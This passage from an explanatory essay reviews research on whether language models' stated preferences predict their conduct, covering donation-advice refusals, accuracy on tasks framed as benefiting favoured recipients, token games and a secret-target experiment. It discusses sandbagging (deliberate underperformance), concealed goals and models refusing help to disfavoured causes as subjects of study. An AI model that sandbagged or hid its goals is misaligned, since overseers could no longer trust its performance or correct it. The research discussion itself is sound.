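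Refusals are more informative because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused to give advice more often on questions about recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Three of the models also changed their reasons. They said that donating was a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals for the most preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 51–61% for the least preferred quarter. But controversy could explain much of this. A controversial organisation may rank low and also trigger the caution that developers train into models, even if the model has no wish to avoid helping it.

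Slama and colleagues then asked the models to answer yes-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ test. The prompts said that the user was in a competition and would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant effect. The model with the clearest effect scored 89.5% for the most preferred recipients and 88.9% for the least preferred.

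They also gave the models 53 research tasks and 16 cybersecurity challenges, which were longer and required tools such as web search and a command line. Each task supposedly benefited one of the model's five most preferred or five least preferred recipients. No model showed a significant difference between the two groups, but the researchers warn that the test had too little data to detect a small one.

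They suggest two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may overwhelm their preferences when the task is framed as helping a user, or the preferences may be shallow associations, strong enough to determine a ranking but too weak to guide action. The difference matters for safety because suppressed preferences could reappear in a model with less helpfulness training, or when it isn't clear what helping would mean.

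Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, was part of the motivation for the study. In a later summary, Slama and colleagues note that they did not measure it directly. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their results provide little evidence about a model that plans to conceal a goal.

### Playing games for tokens

Playing a game with several rounds involves more considerations than giving a single answer. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' choices in 15 tests of social and environmental preferences with their play in three games. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict how the models played.

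The games show why conduct needs interpretation too. In one of them, two players receive 10 tokens each round and decide how many to contribute. Suppose every contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player. Contributing then costs a player 0.4 per token. A player who ignores the future will contribute only if she gives the other player's earnings a weight of more than 1/3, and her own the rest, since

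−0.4 × (1 − a) + 0.8 × a > 0 when a > 1/3

Now suppose the other player copies what she did in the previous round. A completely selfish player who plans ahead will also contribute, because losing 0.4 now brings her 0.8 in the next round. An observer who sees a model contribute can attribute it to generosity without planning or to selfishness with planning. The last round can distinguish these explanations, because the generous player will still contribute while the selfish one will stop once there is no later round to gain from.

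Abels and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the payoffs and the other player's strategy, and estimated preferences and planning together. Different combinations of preferences and planning can still fit the same choices. For example, a player may contribute little because it is indifferent to the other player, doesn't look ahead or gives future rewards little weight.

Models of preferences and planning fitted to one game could still predict choices in the others to some extent. The researchers take this as a sign that the games capture something about the AI models' preferences that the tests miss. The AI models still played only through text, for tokens they couldn't exchange for anything, but their play gave the observer more evidence than an answer about preferences would.

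### Three ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose a model always says that it would rather save 1,000 people than one, but writes equally good essays whether the reward for a good essay is saving 1,000 people or saving one. A researcher could infer the model's goals from what it says, infer them from what it does, or say that it has different goals in different contexts.

If she trusts the statement, she can explain the essays by saying that the model wants to save the 1,000 people but believes the sponsor is fictional. If she trusts the conduct, she can say that the model doesn't care about either outcome and made its choices in the test because it has a separate aim of giving the answers people expect. If she thinks the goal depends on context, she can say that the model cares about lives when asked about lives, and about writing well when asked to write.

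We can express each explanation as utilities. In this table, the extra effort of writing a better essay lowers utility by 1, and q is again the model's estimate of how much that effort raises the chance of the outcome.

| Explanation | Value of saving 1,000 as a prize | Value of saving one as a prize | q | Net gain from extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the statement | 100 | 10 | 0 | −1 for either prize |
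| Trust the conduct | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 for either prize |
| Goal depends on context | 0 as a prize, 100 in a question | 0 as a prize, 10 in a question | 0.5 | −1 for either prize |

In every row, the model has no reason to put extra effort into either essay. The second row also fits the choices in the test if the model has a separate aim of giving expected answers. In all three cases, the preferences are transitive and the model maximises expected utility, so none of the consistency rules discussed so far can be used to choose between the explanations.

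The context-dependent explanation treats "1,000 people saved, in a question" and "1,000 people saved, as a prize" as different outcomes, much as splitting "home" into two outcomes made Maurice's preferences transitive. Like that split, it could fit any record unless we assume that the system has the same goal in every context.

Language models' preferences may depend on context. The preference probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on Gemma gave different readings when the model played an evil character. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found instability even within a single conversation. They asked models to choose a secret target from ten options and answer yes-no questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy what the target was.

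In the version with ten named things, GPT-4o changed its target in about 23% of turns on average, although a checker found no contradictions in its answers to the questions. This is possible because the same answer can be true of both the old and new targets, as when "no" is correct for both a polar bear and a panda. The experiment tested memory for an arbitrary choice, not preferences. The model may never have chosen a target, and may simply have produced one that fitted the conversation whenever someone asked, but its answers were as consistent as if it had kept one target throughout.

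Favoring behavior over stated preferences makes sense for people, who usually have to give something up to act on a preference but not to state one. A model in an experiment usually gives up nothing by acting, and Slama and colleagues note that models may infer that a prompt comes from a researcher. Behavior can also mislead because models make mistakes. A researcher who judged a model's goals by its BoolQ accuracy would have to tell a lack of motivation from a lack of understanding. Relying on stated preferences avoids that problem, but training has shaped those answers.

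A researcher doesn't always need a general policy on whether to rely on stated preferences. A model's stated ranking predicted its donation advice very well, so she can use the ranking to predict that advice. She can ignore it when predicting how well the model will translate a passage, at least for models like the ones Zhou and Ackerman tested.

To learn more about the goal, she would have to test a case in which the explanations make different predictions. She could give the model control of a small donation account, let it check that earlier payments had arrived, and make the next payment depend on how well it does a task. If the model believes that the payment depends on its work, q is no longer 0. Its stated preferences would then predict better work for the outcomes it ranks highly, while its conduct in the essay experiment would predict no difference.

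If the work didn't improve, someone who trusts the stated preferences could still say that the model doubted the payments were real or thought that extra effort wouldn't help. The researcher can weaken that reply by asking the model beforehand how likely it thinks payment is for good work and for poor work. She should also have both sides write down how large a difference they expect before anyone sees the results.
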